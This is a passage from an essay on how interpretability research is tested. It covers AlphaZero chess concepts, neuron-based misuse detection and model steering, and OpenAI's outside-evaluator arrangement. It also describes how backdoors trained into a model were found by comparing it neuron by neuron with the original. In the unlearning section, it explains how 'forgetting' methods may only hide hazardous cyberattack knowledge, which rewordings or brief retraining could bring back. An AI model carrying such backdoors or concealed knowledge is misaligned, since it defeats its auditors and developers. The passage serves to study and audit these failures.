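### Chess concepts for grandmasters

People have also learned from a network's internals. In 2023, Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the ones it rejected. They kept a direction only if positions that illustrated it helped a weaker version of the program learn, and if it seemed to be missing from human games.

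Four leading grandmasters then tried some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's moves in them, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four improved. The researchers had predicted that a direction in a network would correspond to an idea a person could learn and use.

The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied the same number of AlphaZero's best moves without having them sorted by concept. Strong players had been learning from the program's published games for years. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much came from spending an hour or two studying very strong moves.

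### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In the second part of their study, published on 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared their method with both simpler and more resource-intensive methods. They picked out neurons in open models by reading what activated each one and what it wrote to the residual stream, sometimes with the help of a Claude agent. They used no extra training or labelled examples.

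The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model about as well as trained methods did. A classifier is the better choice for a company with thousands of labelled examples, but neurons are more useful when someone has just discovered a new kind of misuse and has no examples yet.

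Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into the model, including backdoors, which appear only when a particular trigger is present. The method needs a copy of the original model, which developers have but outside auditors often will not.

Shone and Dunlap's most interesting result is about unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Developers usually check for forgetting with a multiple-choice test, here the cybersecurity part of a benchmark called WMDP. Most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a low score can't distinguish between the two. In some cases the mechanism resembled a backdoor, with hazardous topics as the trigger. A baseline that doesn't require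 looking inside the model is to retrain it briefly and see whether its score recovers. That could show that the facts were still there, but not what was hiding them.

### Goodfire's work for OpenAI

Companies have begun to bring in outside interpretability researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside groups that would work with its models and staff. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Goodfire's researchers will use Goodfire's platform to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and to help with alignment. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish what it learns as the work goes on.

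Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI is getting the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised outside researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

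A leading company evidently expects interpretability to help it train models, which few would have predicted in 2023, when Casper complained that engineers hardly used the field's tools. But this demand doesn't show how well interpretability performs against a baseline. Goodfire could provide that comparison by publishing which problems in a training run it found and OpenAI's existing monitors missed, and how long its researchers took to find them.

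### What a decisive prediction would look like

The predictions that depended most on knowing a mechanism came mainly from small networks, such as the one-layer models that learned to continue patterns. The clearest practical success on the large models that companies deploy is the probe, which depends least on knowing a mechanism. The best exception is the poodle with dollar signs, where researchers knew what a neuron responded to and used that to find a fault in a real product, though they were still far from understanding how CLIP classifies a picture. The field has made some progress by Lakatos's test and has some useful products by the engineer's test, but the progress and the products mostly come from different work.

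Unlearning would be a good subject for a prediction that passed both tests. Suppose a developer trains a model to forget how to attack computer systems, and its score on a four-choice test drops to 25%, no better than guessing. Before anyone runs the experiment, interpretability researchers study the weights and activations and write down which unusual wordings of the questions will bring the knowledge back and how far the score will rise. A rival team with the same time and computing power sees only the model's outputs and makes its own forecasts. If the score with one new wording is 70%, and the interpretability team forecast 65% while the rival team forecast 30%, their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.16. One accurate forecast could be luck, so the teams would need to forecast the scores for dozens of wordings, including some that change nothing.

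Without the rival team, nobody could tell whether the forecasts required any knowledge of the mechanism. The interpretability researchers should also have to explain why each wording works and identify which part of the model to change to stop it from working, so that a good guess about the wording is not enough.

Lakatos thought researchers could rationally stay with a programme that had fallen behind, as long as they kept an honest public record of how it was doing. Interpretability researchers could start such a record by publishing their forecasts in advance and keeping the wrong ones in it.
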